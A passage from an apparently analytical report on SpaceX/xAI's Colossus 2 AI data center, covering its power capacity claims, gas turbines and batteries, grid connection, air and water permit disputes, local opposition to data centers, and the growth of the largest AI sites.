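A partial opening could technically meet the deadline. Spam may be ready first, because it already has a shell and a simpler network, and SpaceX could start one hall at Gun Range while the others are unfinished. Knuhtsen and colleagues say Colossus 2 will add nearly 2 GW in just under a year, which would require much more than a partial opening. Epoch AI estimates an increase of about 1 GW in the year to October 28. That is still about 80 MW a month, compared with 40 at New Carlisle and 55 at Abilene after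 they opened.

### The claim of "almost 2GW"

When Musk announced MACROHARDRR in December 2025, he said it would bring xAI's training compute to "almost 2GW" but did not say when. On November 6, 2026, Epoch AI still listed Colossus 2 at 946 MW of IT power, less than half of that. Three weeks later it raised the figure to 1,246 MW.

The lower figure described Colossus 2 in mid-June and the higher one on October 28, so the site did not gain 300 MW in those three weeks. In early November, Epoch AI's ranking still put New Carlisle first, although Colossus 2 had already overtaken it.

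The 2 GW claim also covered more than Colossus 2. Bloomberg Law reports it as xAI's total capacity, including the 340 MW at Colossus 1. Data Center Frontier instead applies it to a planned $20 billion campus in Mississippi. That budget is too small for 2 GW if it includes the chips. Epoch AI estimates that the first 946 MW at Colossus 2 cost $35.8 billion, and at that rate $20 billion would buy only about 530 MW.

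It is still unclear what kind of power Musk meant. The company's total depends heavily on which measure is used and on whether MiniHard is included, which was not one of the three buildings he was counting.

| Measure | The three buildings in the claim, June 2026 | The same three plus MiniHard, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPU server power | 1.13 GW | 1.39 GW |
| IT power | 1.29 GW | 1.59 GW |
| Facility power | 1.75 GW | 2.16 GW |

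The IT power figures come from Epoch AI. The other rows use its factor of 1.14 for network and storage, and peak PUEs of 1.35 at Colossus 2 and 1.4 at Colossus 1.

Different definitions could therefore explain almost the whole gap. On the most generous reading, the three buildings had 1.75 GW by June, which could be described as "almost 2GW". But SpaceX does not seem to measure its capacity that way, since its prospectus uses GPU server power, the smallest of the three measures. Its figure of 1.4 GW for the whole company at the end of June is close to the estimated IT power of 1.29 GW and well below the facility power.

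By the measures the company uses elsewhere, it had 1.4 to 1.6 GW in late October 2026, or 70 to 80% of 2 GW, and it needed a fourth building to reach that capacity. The three original buildings may have had somewhat more than the table shows, because Musk counted 110,000 more chips at Colossus 2 in September than Epoch AI had in June. Those chips would add about 235 MW of IT power and bring the three buildings to about 1.5 GW.

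The claim is harder to defend because it refers to "training". xAI rents Colossus 1 to Anthropic mainly for inference, which leaves at most the 1,246 MW at Colossus 2 for training, minus whatever the tenants there use. But xAI had not yet signed those contracts in December 2025, and the chips can still train models if the tenants leave.

The 2 GW figure was therefore early but possible. If Epoch AI's projection for Colossus 2 is correct, xAI as a whole will have about 2.1 GW of IT power in the first quarter of 2027, 12 to 15 months after Musk's post.

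## Electricity: gas turbines, batteries and the grid

Colossus 2 had working computers by October 2025 but was not connected to the Tennessee Valley Authority's grid until the end of November 2026. In the 13 months between, it ran on gas turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. The grid could not deliver enough electricity on the company's schedule, Gaffney reports in *SpaceXAI’s Colossus data center is fueling a massive backlash*.

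### From a power request to a live connection

A developer first tells the utility how much power it wants, where, and from what date. Engineers then simulate the network with the new load added to check whether the other lines could carry the power if one failed. If they could not, the engineers list the upgrades needed, such as a new line or a larger transformer, and the developer agrees to pay its share. The utility orders equipment, secures land for any new line and starts building only after the developer agrees. When one applicant withdraws, the results can change for everyone behind it in the queue, and the engineers may have to repeat their studies.

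Getting a grid connection usually takes much longer than putting up a building. JLL puts the national average at four years from request to delivery, while the shells at Abilene and in Iowa took two to eleven months. The slowest approvals take as long as a decade, according to Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review. A developer can speed up its own site by hiring more workers, but it has little control over a utility's studies or the route of a power line.

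Part of the queue is speculative, because a developer that doesn't know where it will get power can apply in several places for the same project. After an Ohio utility introduced a tariff that made large customers commit money, its list of planned demand shrank from more than 30 GW to 13 GW, according to BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026). A well-funded project may therefore face a shorter wait than the average suggests, once utilities have removed speculative applications. BloombergNEF cautions that most such policies are too new for anyone to measure their effect on waiting times.

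SpaceX's own grid connection was quick once it had approval. TVA's board approved a load of more than 100 MW on August 20, 2026, according to Voltgrid News, and The Daily Memphian's *SpacesXSI connected to the TVA grid* reports that the company and TVA were "officially linked" by November 30. That took 102 days, while Colossus 1 took 175 days to go from board approval to full operation on grid power. TVA said SpaceX would build the transmission lines and transformers itself, so less of the schedule depended on the utility. But the 102 days exclude the application and studies, and crews may have started work before the vote. xAI had bought the first warehouse almost 21 months before the connection.

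### How a site makes its own power

Gas turbines on trailers, which a company can rent, are the quickest generators to install. Crews park them on a prepared pad, connect them to a gas main and feed their output through transformers into the site's own network. xAI rented turbines from Solaris Energy Infrastructure, which owned about 600 MW of them in September 2025. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues found that about 400 MW of that served xAI, including seven 35 MW turbines already running at Southaven.

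Companies rent turbines while they wait for larger or more permanent plants, which are harder to get. The most efficient gas plants use the hot exhaust of a large turbine to make steam for a second one, and they turn about 60% of the gas's energy into electricity, compared with 35 to 40% for a turbine alone. Martos writes in *U.S. gas power proposals tied to data centers nearly double*, an analysis for the research group Global Energy Monitor, that the three leading turbine makers report growing backlogs and waits of several years. Developers are therefore turning to reciprocating engines, which work like very large truck engines, and to smaller turbines derived from aircraft engines.

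Smaller turbines can also take a long time to arrive in quantity. In 2025 xAI and Solaris formed a joint venture to own about 900 MW of turbines, in addition to the 240 MW at Colossus 1. Solaris expected all of them to be running by the second quarter of 2027, more than a year and a half later. The permanent plant that Mississippi has approved for Southaven will still use small turbines, 41 of them with a total capacity of 1.2 GW, or about 29 MW each.

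A site without a grid connection also needs spare machines, because turbines break down and need regular maintenance. Small turbines make the spares cheaper. A site that needs 1,200 MW could run three 400 MW turbines but would need a fourth to cover the loss of one, which adds a third to the capacity. With 35 MW turbines, it would need 35, and four spares would add only 11%. Turbines also produce less in hot weather, when the cooling equipment needs the most power. A plant's nameplate capacity (the sum of its machines' rated outputs) therefore overstates how much computing it can support.

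Gas for the turbines has to come by pipeline, because at 37% efficiency a gigawatt of turbines burns more than 200 million cubic feet a day, far more than trucks could practically deliver. The old Duke Energy site in Southaven probably made both gas and grid connections easier, since former power stations tend to have large gas and power lines nearby.

### What the batteries do

A training run is a difficult load for a small power system. The chips exchange results after every step, so they all calculate and then wait at the same time, which can make the site's power use rise and fall every few seconds. If the run crashes, much of the load disappears at once. A generator speeds up when its load suddenly falls, which raises the frequency of the current. If the change is too large, safety equipment shuts the generator down. A large grid has thousands of other customers and generators to absorb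 the change, but an isolated site has only its own turbines.

Batteries can respond within a fraction of a second. They charge when the chips' power use drops and discharge when it rises, so the load on the turbines stays nearly constant. Satellite images from 2025 showed the first Tesla Megapacks, batteries the size of shipping containers, beside Colossus 2. By November 2026 SpaceX was installing 5.9 gigawatt-hours (GWh) of batteries. Knuhtsen and colleagues write that this could soon be the largest battery installation in the world.

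Smoothing swings in power use takes far less than 5.9 GWh of storage. If a site's power use fell by 300 MW for two seconds, the batteries would have to absorb only about 0.17 MWh. The full 5.9 GWh could run all of Colossus 2, including cooling, for three and a half hours at its estimated peak of about 1.7 GW, which would give crews time to restart turbines after a failure.

The batteries would also let the site stop drawing from the grid when demand peaks on a hot day. BloombergNEF lists "non-firm" connections, in which the customer accepts such interruptions, as one way to connect sooner. The batteries may have helped SpaceX get a connection of this kind, but TVA's board did not disclose the agreement.

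### The price of not waiting

Building a power plant generally costs more than connecting to the grid, Newsroom America notes, but the difference is small compared with the value of the computing. AI data centers can bring in $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt, according to a Cleanview estimate that Gaffney cites. One megawatt running all year uses 8,760 megawatt-hours, so if on-site power cost $50 more per megawatt-hour than grid power, a large premium, the extra cost would be about $440,000 a year, or around 4% of revenue. Losing one month of revenue to a delay would cost about as much as paying that premium for two years.

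The power plant is also a modest part of the investment. Martos puts the capital cost of all 378 GW of gas power in development in the United States at more than $647 billion, or about $1.7 billion per gigawatt. Anthropic paid about $2 billion per gigawatt, or $3.4 billion for commitments covering 1.7 GW of heavy-duty gas generators, according to Better Data Center Project. Each gigawatt of IT power at Colossus 2 cost about $38 billion and may need nearly 1.9 GW of generators, including capacity for cooling and spare turbines. At those prices, the generators would cost $3.2 billion to $3.7 billion, a tenth or less of that $38 billion.

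Colossus 2 offers a rough test of whether buying turbines is worthwhile. Epoch AI's dates and power estimates imply that the site provided the equivalent of about 670 MW of computing for a full year before it had a grid connection. At Cleanview's rate, that would be worth $6.7 billion to $8 billion. Buying all the turbines at Southaven at the peak would have cost $3 billion to $3.6 billion, and fuel perhaps another $300 million if gas cost $4 per million British thermal units. The revenue is partly hypothetical because xAI used much of the computing to train its own models instead of renting it out. But the turbines would still have been worth buying at half that revenue, especially since SpaceX can use them again elsewhere.

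### Southaven's growth and the grid link

After objections to its turbines in Memphis, xAI put the power plant for its second site in Mississippi.

| Date | Temporary turbines | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024, Memphis | at least 16 | 105 MW |
| September 2025, Southaven | 7 | 245 MW |
| February 2026, Southaven | 27 | about 495 MW |
| July 2026, Southaven | 69 | about 1,775 MW |
| End of August 2026, Southaven | 58, if SpaceX added none | about 1,490 MW |
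| Early December 2026, Southaven (planned) | 21 | about 540 MW |
| End of 2026, Southaven (planned) | 12 | about 310 MW |

The last three capacities are estimates that assume the remaining turbines have the same average size as those present in July. The July capacity, from Gaffney, is well above the permanent plant's 1.2 GW. State regulators counted the 69 turbines, more than twice as many as the company had previously acknowledged. The Daily Memphian's *SpaceXAI removes 11 controversial turbines from Southaven* reports the first removals in August.

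The plant's capacity more than tripled between February and July, while SpaceX was filling its second warehouse. In June, Colossus 2 needed up to about 1,280 MW, including cooling. More than a quarter of the July capacity could therefore be kept in reserve, at least until MiniHard opened in the fall.

Voltgrid News points out that Musk's unconfirmed figure of almost 1 GW for the new 500-kilovolt link is up to ten times the minimum that TVA's board had approved. The planned turbine removals provide an indirect check on that figure. On December 2, The Daily Memphian's *Southaven mayor says SpaceXSI will cut turbines, build 64-foot wall* reported that the company would cut its turbines to 21 that week and 12 by the end of the year.

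Large sites typically use 60 to 80% of their capacity, which at Colossus 2 would be about 1.0 to 1.35 GW. Twelve turbines could supply 310 MW, or 420 MW if all were 35 MW machines. The grid would have to provide the remaining 0.6 to 1 GW, so Musk's figure is plausible and a supply of little more than 100 MW is not. The grid may be providing less if some of the permanent turbines are already running and are not included in the count of 12.

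By the same arithmetic, two of SpaceX's plans are hard to reconcile. Musk expects Colossus 2 to double by early January, which would raise its typical power use to 2.0–2.7 GW. Together, a gigawatt from TVA and the output of 12 turbines would supply at most 1.4 GW. SpaceX would need to have most of its permanent plant running by then, keep more of the temporary turbines, or leave many of the new chips switched off.

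Knuhtsen and colleagues write that SpaceX plans to move the turbines it removes from Southaven to other sites. The company has also paid $1 billion for APR Energy, which owns a fleet of mobile gas and diesel generators, according to ServerNews' *SpaceX/xAI построит четвёртый ЦОД в Мемфисе и избавится от «нелегальных» газовых турбин* (2026). A company that keeps building new sites can reuse the same machines at each one until it is connected to the grid.

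### The dispute over air permits

A gas plant of this size normally needs an air permit before it can operate. The permit limits its emissions, and getting one can take many months. Mississippi's regulators decided that portable equipment could run for up to a year without a permit, and xAI installed its turbines under that decision.

Such an exemption is easier to justify for a generator that a contractor brings in for a few months than for a plant that, as Gaffney notes, rivaled the largest in the state. A truck could tow away any one of the turbines, so if each had its own one-year limit, a company could run a plant indefinitely by replacing them in turn. People nearby breathe the turbines' combined exhaust whether or not the turbines are mobile. Food & Water Watch, a campaign group, cites an estimate that 35 unpermitted turbines at the first Memphis site could emit 1,200 to 2,000 tons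 a year of nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog.

The NAACP, a civil-rights organization, sued in April 2026, calling the Southaven operation an unpermitted power plant. In June the Justice Department asked to join the case on xAI's side and urged the court to dismiss it. According to Gaffney, the department argued that turning off the site's electricity would harm national security and progress in AI. A Pentagon official said under oath that Grok was one of only four proprietary frontier models able to support national-security work. The harm a shutdown would do has no bearing on whether the turbines needed permits.

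At the end of July, SpaceX agreed with the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality to remove all 69 temporary turbines, according to *SpaceXAI to remove 69 temporary turbines at Southaven facility by 2027* (Nguyen, 2026). *SpaceX Sets July 2027 Removal For 69 Luddites Gas Turbines* (Rhodes, 2026) gives the deadline as July 2027. In its public reply, the company said it was already removing the turbines rapidly and reconfiguring electrical equipment to make the plant quieter. ServerNews points out that little will change for the neighbors, because the permanent plant also consists of gas turbines.

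The agreement put little burden on SpaceX. The temporary turbines had already served most of their purpose when the state set a deadline. A turbine running in September 2025 could stay for 22 months, nearly twice the original limit, and the deadline leaves time to finish the permanent plant. Mississippi approved that plant in March and later upheld the permit. Now that SpaceX has a grid connection, it is removing the turbines much faster than the agreement requires.

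### How much of the 177 GW will be built

Powering a data center with its own gas plant was rare when xAI did it in 2024. Between June and October 2026, the operating capacity of such plants in the United States nearly doubled and the capacity under construction roughly quadrupled, according to *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW* (Thomas, 2026). In March, the federal government encouraged the practice by introducing a voluntary pledge for developers to bring their own power (Ramanan, 2026, *“Bring Your Own Power” Can’t Fix Data Centers’ Emissions Problem*).

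Earthjustice's *The AI Gas Rush* (2026), written with Better Data Center Project, counts 177 GW of planned gas capacity for data centers, equal to 23% of peak U.S. electricity demand in 2025. Nine of the projects are 4.5 GW or larger. BloombergNEF's count is 165 GW, according to EconoTimes' *BNEF Tracks 181 GW of Proposed Gas-Fired Capacity Alongside Data Centers* (2026).

| Count | Planned US capacity | Published |
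|---|---|---|
| Martos | 189 GW | August 2026 |
| Earthjustice | 177 GW | October 2026 |
| BloombergNEF | 165 GW | November 2026 |
| Newsroom America | more than 115 GW | November 2026 |

The counts differ because each organization decides which proposals are firm enough to include and how closely a plant must be tied to a data center. The counts are also not fully independent, since Earthjustice used data from both Global Energy Monitor and Cleanview.

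Cleanview counts 4.9 GW operating and 15.8 GW under construction, for a total of 20.7 GW, or 12% of Earthjustice's total. Martos counted 16.9 GW under construction at midyear.

Historically, about 30% of proposed gas projects in the United States have entered commercial operation. *Gas hype vs. reality* (Geman and Harder, 2026) reports that Thomas expects only 20 to 25% this time, because many depend on uncertain data-center projects. That estimate covers all gas plants in development, but the same share of the 177 GW would be 35 to 44 GW. On-site plants could do worse than average, since a plant built for one data center is not needed if the developer abandons the data center. They could also do better, because their owners stand to earn so much from an early start.

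The estimate of 35 to 44 GW is a better guide than the data in *An Inflection Point for the U.S. Power Sector* (Taylor and Reolfi, 2026), which seem to suggest a much higher completion rate. The paper reports that developers had 51.6 GW of fossil-fuel plants planned at the start of 2025 and canceled only 2.9% of that capacity during the year. Its list covers the whole power sector but is less than a third as long as Earthjustice's, so it probably leaves out most of the early announcements. The data also cover just one year, and a project can slip for years without being canceled. Martos warns, though, that it is now almost impossible to tell serious proposals from the others.

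In July, Southaven had 1.4 to 1.9 GW of turbines for each gigawatt of IT power at Colossus 2, depending on whether MiniHard is included. At those ratios, 35 to 44 GW of gas generators could supply only about 19 to 31 GW of IT power.

Permit rules are stricter in areas with poor air quality, and Better Data Center Project's *Where is “Bring Your Own Power” being built?* (2026) finds that developers often choose sites for these plants just outside those areas. Four projects are within a few miles of the boundary of the Dallas-Fort Worth ozone area. Building outside the boundary makes permitting faster, but the exhaust can still drift into the area.

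Many developers describe their power plants as temporary, but BloombergNEF warns that some may keep running long after they connect to the grid, because this could be profitable for their owners. SpaceX is cutting its use of turbines as soon as it has a grid connection, though it also plans a permanent plant at the same site.

### Can buyers pay their way around the shortage?

Parekh (2026), in the industry newsletter *AI*, calls electricity the binding constraint on AI data centers, ahead of chips, money and land. If so, compute can grow only as fast as utilities and turbine makers allow. The opposing view is that a company willing to pay can always find a way to get power. Generators are cheap compared with chips, which supports this view. So does a study of Anthropic, summarized in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, which found that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to compute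 growth.

SpaceX is the best evidence that money can shorten the wait for power. It powered the world's largest AI site without a grid connection and got a connection within 21 months. Yet Meta is at least as rich, and it still has finished tents in Ohio waiting for gas plants and finished buildings in Louisiana waiting for a utility to supply power. Meta may have judged that starting earlier was not worth the trouble, since it can delay buying the chips. Money alone also doesn't explain SpaceX's advantage, because SpaceX was more willing to run turbines before it had permits for them.

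A strategy that worked for one company may not work for all of them. In 2025 xAI alone was using two-thirds of Solaris's fleet, and SpaceX bought APR Energy, gaining control of more machines that its competitors might have rented. When supply is fixed in the short run, a buyer who pays more gets machines sooner but doesn't increase the supply. By the Southaven ratios, all the on-site gas capacity operating or under construction in the country could run 11 to 15 GW of IT power, while Anthropic alone has contracted for 15 GW of compute. On-site gas will supply only about a quarter of the power at Anthropic's known sites, so they still depend on the grid for most of their power.

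SpaceX may also be running short of power. In August Musk said the company wanted far more power than its chips needed, but in November Knuhtsen and colleagues counted more than 9 GW of planned SpaceX data centers and only a little over 8 GW of power. They say SpaceX now builds so fast that it often finds the power partway through construction. The shortfall is manageable for a project due in 2027.

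Through 2027, a shortage of power is therefore more likely to delay particular sites and favor the boldest buyers than to stop the growth of compute. The risk is greater after that, when the rented fleets are fully in use and each additional gigawatt requires a new turbine or power line. Higher prices should encourage manufacturers to expand, but a new factory takes years to pay for itself. If three-quarters of the proposed power plants are never built, as Thomas expects, manufacturers have good reason to expand cautiously.

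## Land, permits and local opposition

A developer that has chips and a power supply still needs land where local law allows a data center. It also needs water and drains, a road that can carry transformers, and up to several thousand construction workers. An old factory or warehouse comes with some of these.

### What an industrial site already has

| Need | What an existing industrial building usually has | What the new owner still has to arrange |
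|---|---|---|
| Land | A leveled plot with a building on it | Space outside for cooling, a substation and perhaps generators |
| Zoning | Industrial zoning, which may already allow data centers | Design approval, construction permits, air permits for generators |
| Water and sewerage | Mains sized for a factory | Larger connections, if the cooling evaporates water |
| Roads | Truck access and loading docks | Usually little |
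| Workers | A city within commuting distance, in many cases | Nearly as many electricians and pipefitters as a new building needs |

A data center's water use depends mostly on how it is cooled. Evaporating a gallon of water removes about 2.5 kilowatt-hours of heat, so a site cooled only by evaporation would lose roughly 9,400 gallons a day per megawatt. At 340 MW, the cooling towers that xAI added to Colossus 1 could evaporate about 3.2 million gallons a day at full load. webhosting.today's *11 US states want to ban data centers* (2026) gives a figure of 5 million gallons a day for a large data center, as much as a town of 50,000 people. Air-cooled chillers like those at Colossus 2 use hardly any water but more electricity.

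Cooling towers also need a drain, because evaporation leaves behind minerals that operators have to flush out. SpaceX has promised Memphis a plant that would treat wastewater for reuse in cooling. After delays, construction is due to resume in January 2027, according to the Daily Memphian's *After delays, officials confirm construction of SpaceXSI’s wastewater-treatment plant will resume*.

### Zoning and the Southaven land swap

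A zoning code lists the uses that each district allows. If data centers are on the list, the owner typically needs approval only for the design. If they aren't, local officials have to change the zoning first, usually after a public hearing, and in some places voters can overrule them. Opponents therefore usually get a chance to stop a project before construction only if it needs a zoning change.

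Southaven allows data centers in its industrial zones because the zoning permits storage warehouses, including those for "data storage". When SpaceX wanted the city's police and fire training ground for its Gun Range project, the aldermen had little to decide except whether to sell the land and approve the design. Alderman Charlie Hoots cast the only vote against the design. "We don't have any control of it," he said, adding that he wished the city had a data-center ordinance. He also worried that SpaceX kept starting projects without finishing them.

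Still, he understood why the city had agreed to part with the land, calling the company's offer one that Southaven "couldn't really refuse". The city gave up 51 acres in exchange for 69 acres elsewhere and $40 million for new facilities. The cash alone comes to about $780,000 an acre. xAI had paid $800,000 an acre for the Tulane Road property in Memphis, which came with a million-square-foot warehouse. Counting the 69 acres, SpaceX probably paid more per acre for the training ground, evidently because it valued being next to the power plant more than having a usable building. The $40 million is still only about 0.1% of what the chips and facilities at this site and the Spam warehouse would cost at Colossus 2's average.

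### Building before the permits arrive

Rain can wash mud and chemicals from a construction site into streams, so Mississippi requires a water permit before work begins. SpaceX's subsidiary MZX Tech applied for permits in Southaven in 2026. At a meeting in July, state regulators realized that the company had already started building, and the work had affected about 30 acres (Rozier 2026, *SpaceXAI could face $6.1M in Southaven water permit fines*). Inspectors visited the next day and found no protection around the storm drains at the MACROHARDRR warehouse, where construction seemed to have started around the beginning of the year. The warehouse's last construction permit had expired in 2023, so the company needed a new permit even though it had bought an existing building.

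On July 16, the inspectors also found work under way at the former training ground, nearly seven weeks before the aldermen approved the design of the data center there. Any build time counted from that approval will therefore be too short.

SpaceX told investors in October that it might have to pay up to $6.1 million in penalties for potential environmental violations. These were at three sites, according to the Daily Memphian's *SpaceX facing $6.1 million in penalties for potential environmental violations*. The maximum penalty is $25,000 a day, so $6.1 million would equal 244 days at that rate, spread over the sites. The regulator has not confirmed the amount. SpaceX says it is cooperating and wants to settle everything in a single order.

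Fines of this size can't deter a company in SpaceX's position. MACROHARDRR probably had at most 456 MW of IT power in June. At the revenue per megawatt that Cleanview estimates, a building with that much power would bring in $12.5 million to $15 million a day, enough to cover the whole $6.1 million in 10 to 12 hours. Delaying the opening by a month to wait for the permit would have cost SpaceX around $400 million in revenue and saved it $750,000 in fines for each site. It might have avoided both the delay and the fines by applying earlier. The larger legal risk is an order to stop work, because each idle day would cost about 500 times the maximum daily fine.

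### Noise and the homes nearby

People who live near the Southaven plant are exposed to its noise and exhaust around the clock. *Drone Footage Shows Musk's AI Power Plant Flouting Clean Air Regulations* (Simon, 2026) describes the surrounding area as a Black community. SpaceX faces a lawsuit over noise and the NAACP's suit over air pollution. In December 2026, the city's mayor said the company would build a 64-foot wall.

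The company has also offered to buy homes near its data centers. Royer (2026) found in county property records that a SpaceX affiliate bought three houses in October (*3 homes, several acres in Southaven sold to SpaceXAI affiliate*). Buying a house costs SpaceX little and lets the owner move away, but it doesn't help people on the next street, who still live beside the plant and have fewer neighbors.

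### Ballots, moratoria and polls

Voters in 10 states voted on 41 local data center measures on November 3, 2026, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Some of the measures would have helped developers, although CNBC describes them all as proposed restrictions. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that voters approved 27 measures against data centers and defeated 13 in favor of them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposal for extra reviews. Nine of the 40 results against data centers were only advisory.

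Ohio, where Meta is building Prometheus, had 21 of the measures. Trapnell (2026) reports in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* that four Ohio towns banned data centers that use more than 25 MW. A fifth, Grove City, will now hold a public vote on any development that needs more than 50 acres, 20 MW or 500,000 gallons of water a day. A frontier AI site, whether a new campus or a converted warehouse, would exceed both power thresholds many times over.

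By August, before the election, more than 100 local governments had banned or restricted data centers, according to the law firm McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026). Some local governments acted without a project to stop. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) reports that Independence County, Arkansas, adopted a moratorium through 2031 because its water supply is limited, and that Superior, Wisconsin, paused data center construction for a year after Google proposed a data center in a neighboring town.

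States have been more hesitant to impose moratoriums. Legislators in 15 states have introduced moratorium bills, according to a North Dakota Legislature memo (2026). Maine's legislature passed one, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it in April (Built In, *These States Are Slamming the Brakes on Data Centers*). In July, New York became the first state with a moratorium when Governor Kathy Hochul paused state environmental permits for new hyperscale data centers for up to a year. She said that progress should not bring higher utility bills, strained water supplies or noise (King, 2026, *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium*). Texas has halted new grid connections for data centers until it completes an audit. This could delay sites that depend on the grid, but developers with their own gas plants may be able to go ahead.

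Local opposition to data centers has grown quickly. In a March 2026 Gallup poll, 71% of Americans opposed an AI data center in their area, more than the highest opposition Gallup has recorded to a local nuclear plant (63%, in 2001), according to Pluribus News' *Data centers plunge in popularity as energy costs rise*. Opponents most often cited water use, energy use and utility bills. The Annenberg Public Policy Center has since measured a further 12-point rise in local opposition.

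*Americans' views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy, 2026) reports that the Pew Research Center asked about specific effects of data centers in January and again in the summer.

| Share of adults who see a mostly bad effect on | January 2026 | August 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life in the surrounding area | 30% | 49% | 19 points |
| The environment | 39% | 54% | 15 points |
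| Household energy bills | 38% | 50% | 12 points |
| Jobs in the area | 15% | 24% | 9 points |
| Local tax income | 12% | 21% | 9 points |

Fewer people think data centers harm jobs and tax revenue, the benefits that supporters emphasize. President Trump has accused communities of choosing poverty when they reject data centers, according to TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* (2026).

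Secrecy also causes conflict. Companies prefer to keep a project confidential while they negotiate, as xAI did in Memphis, so residents learn about it when little is left to decide. The climate company Relae, which tracks canceled data centers, lists lack of transparency among the main issues for communities.

### How many projects has opposition stopped?

AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data centers near you* (2026) labels a project "contested" if it faces a lawsuit, appeal or permit fight, "blocked" if a council, board or court has refused it, and "canceled" if the developer has given it up. A contested project may still go ahead. Most published totals combine at least two of these groups.

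Relae, whose count is one of the strictest, found that opposition stopped 16 projects in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven a year earlier (Johnson, 2026, *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*). Local governments formally denied seven of the 16 and stopped four through zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five (McLaren, 2026, *Data center cancellations double*). Heatmap News' *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) counts cancellations that followed sustained local opposition, while Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) combines blocked and delayed projects. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) gives Data Center Watch's figures for the second quarter.

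| Count | Status | Period | Projects | Planned investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relae | Blocked or canceled | July to September 2026 | 16 | $64 billion |
| Heatmap News | Canceled | July to September 2026 | not given | about $130 billion |
| Heatmap News | Canceled | January to September 2026 | not given | at least $260 billion |
| Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | January to March 2026 | at least 75 | about $130 billion |
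| TechSpot | Blocked or delayed | April to June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion |
| Heatmap News | Contested | October 2026 | not given | about $1 trillion |

For the same three months, Heatmap's total is twice Relae's, so the dollar figures are rough. Heatmap's total is probably an undercount because only about 60% of projects disclose their planned investment. But a developer facing opposition may cancel for another reason, such as losing a tenant. The totals also don't show how many developers moved the same project to another town. If most did, opposition would delay capacity much more often than prevent it.

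At Colossus 2's cost of about $38 billion per gigawatt, $260 billion would pay for 7 GW of IT power, or considerably more if the developers' figures exclude chips. Little of this capacity would have been ready soon, because proposals are most likely to fail at an early stage, according to Heatmap. Crews had started clearing land for New Carlisle, Abilene, both Fairwater sites, Prometheus and Hyperion by the end of 2024, before most of this opposition arose. New Carlisle and Abilene then took about 16 months to begin operating, so a project that failed in late 2026 would probably not have supplied any compute before 2028.

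### Do conversions avoid the opposition?

Local opposition gives builders a reason to look for land that is already zoned for data centers. In Wilmington, Ohio, voters rejected all four measures that would have rezoned residential land for industry and allowed data centers there. A company that buys a warehouse in an industrial zone may avoid such a vote. Builders may also prefer states that welcome them, as xAI did when it put its second power plant in Mississippi.

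National data show little sign of a general move to old industrial sites. Most planned data centers are in rural areas, particularly in the South and Midwest (Radde, 2026, *Most new data centers in the U.S. are coming to rural areas*), whereas 87% of existing ones are in urban areas (Hatfield, 2026, *Key Facts About U.S. Data Centers*). Cheap land and access to power are more likely causes of the shift to rural areas than local opposition, because Radde's analysis dates from April, before many of the moratoria.

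Building on a former industrial site doesn't guarantee local acceptance, even without turbines. In Janesville, Wisconsin, a developer wants to put a data center on a former General Motors site, and voters decided in November that any project there costing more than $450 million will need their approval. At Colossus 2's cost per megawatt, $450 million would buy only about 12 MW. States that have welcomed data centers can also restrict them. Texas has the second-largest number of planned data centers in the country, but it halted grid connections.

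Gas turbines can make a conversion at least as unpopular as a new campus. Without turbines, neighbors of the Southaven warehouse might have noticed little except the cooling fans, but they can hear and smell a gas plant. Both of SpaceX's conversions led to disputes over turbines. Both cases involve the same company, which ran turbines before it had air permits, so a more careful owner might have met less resistance.

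Opposition in Southaven has so far been less effective because it came later. Local governments stopped most of the projects in Relae's count by refusing permission or banning that use of the land. In Southaven, the zoning already allowed data centers, and the plant was running before the NAACP sued. A federal judge has allowed the suit to proceed (Ireland, 2026, *Mississippi Court Rejects SpaceX’s Bid to Toss Out Southaven Turbines Lawsuit*), but by then Colossus 2 had run on turbine power for about a year.

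Companies that convert warehouses later may have less time. In August, the nearby city of Olive Branch passed strict limits on data centers. Its planning director, Venard Asongayi, criticized how the codes in Memphis and Southaven classify warehouses, since a data center can have very different needs from an ordinary warehouse.

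## How fast the largest sites and training runs have grown

The largest AI data centers have kept growing quickly, although power shortages and local opposition have delayed individual projects. In June 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data center had doubled every seven months since August 2024, or 3.3 times a year. In a September study, Epoch AI found that the record for IT power had doubled every ten months, or 2.3 times a year. The compute used to train frontier language models has grown faster than either, increasing about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI.

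### The record holders

The table lists the computing capacity records from the June study and two that Colossus 2 has set since. All figures are Epoch AI's estimates.

| Date | Site | H100-equivalents | IT power | H100-equivalents per MW | New or converted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 11, 2024 | Google's campus in Papillion, Nebraska | 80,000 | 237 MW | 340 | New |
| September 2, 2024 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 | 139 MW | 720 | Converted |
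| February 17, 2025 | Colossus 1 | 200,000 | 278 MW | 720 | Converted |
| June 23, 2025 | New Carlisle | 300,000 | 398 MW | 750 | New |
| October 14, 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta | 370,000 | 321 MW | 1,150 | New |
| December 23, 2025 | New Carlisle | 470,000 | 626 MW | 750 | New |
| February 27, 2026 | Prometheus | 490,000, probably too high | uncertain | uncertain | New |
| March 23, 2026 | New Carlisle | 690,000 | 910 MW | 760 | New |
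| May 28, 2026 | Prometheus | 760,000, since lowered to 419,000 | uncertain | uncertain | New |
| June 15, 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,112,000 | 946 MW | 1,180 | Converted |
| October 28, 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,475,000 | 1,246 MW | 1,180 | Two converted buildings and one new |

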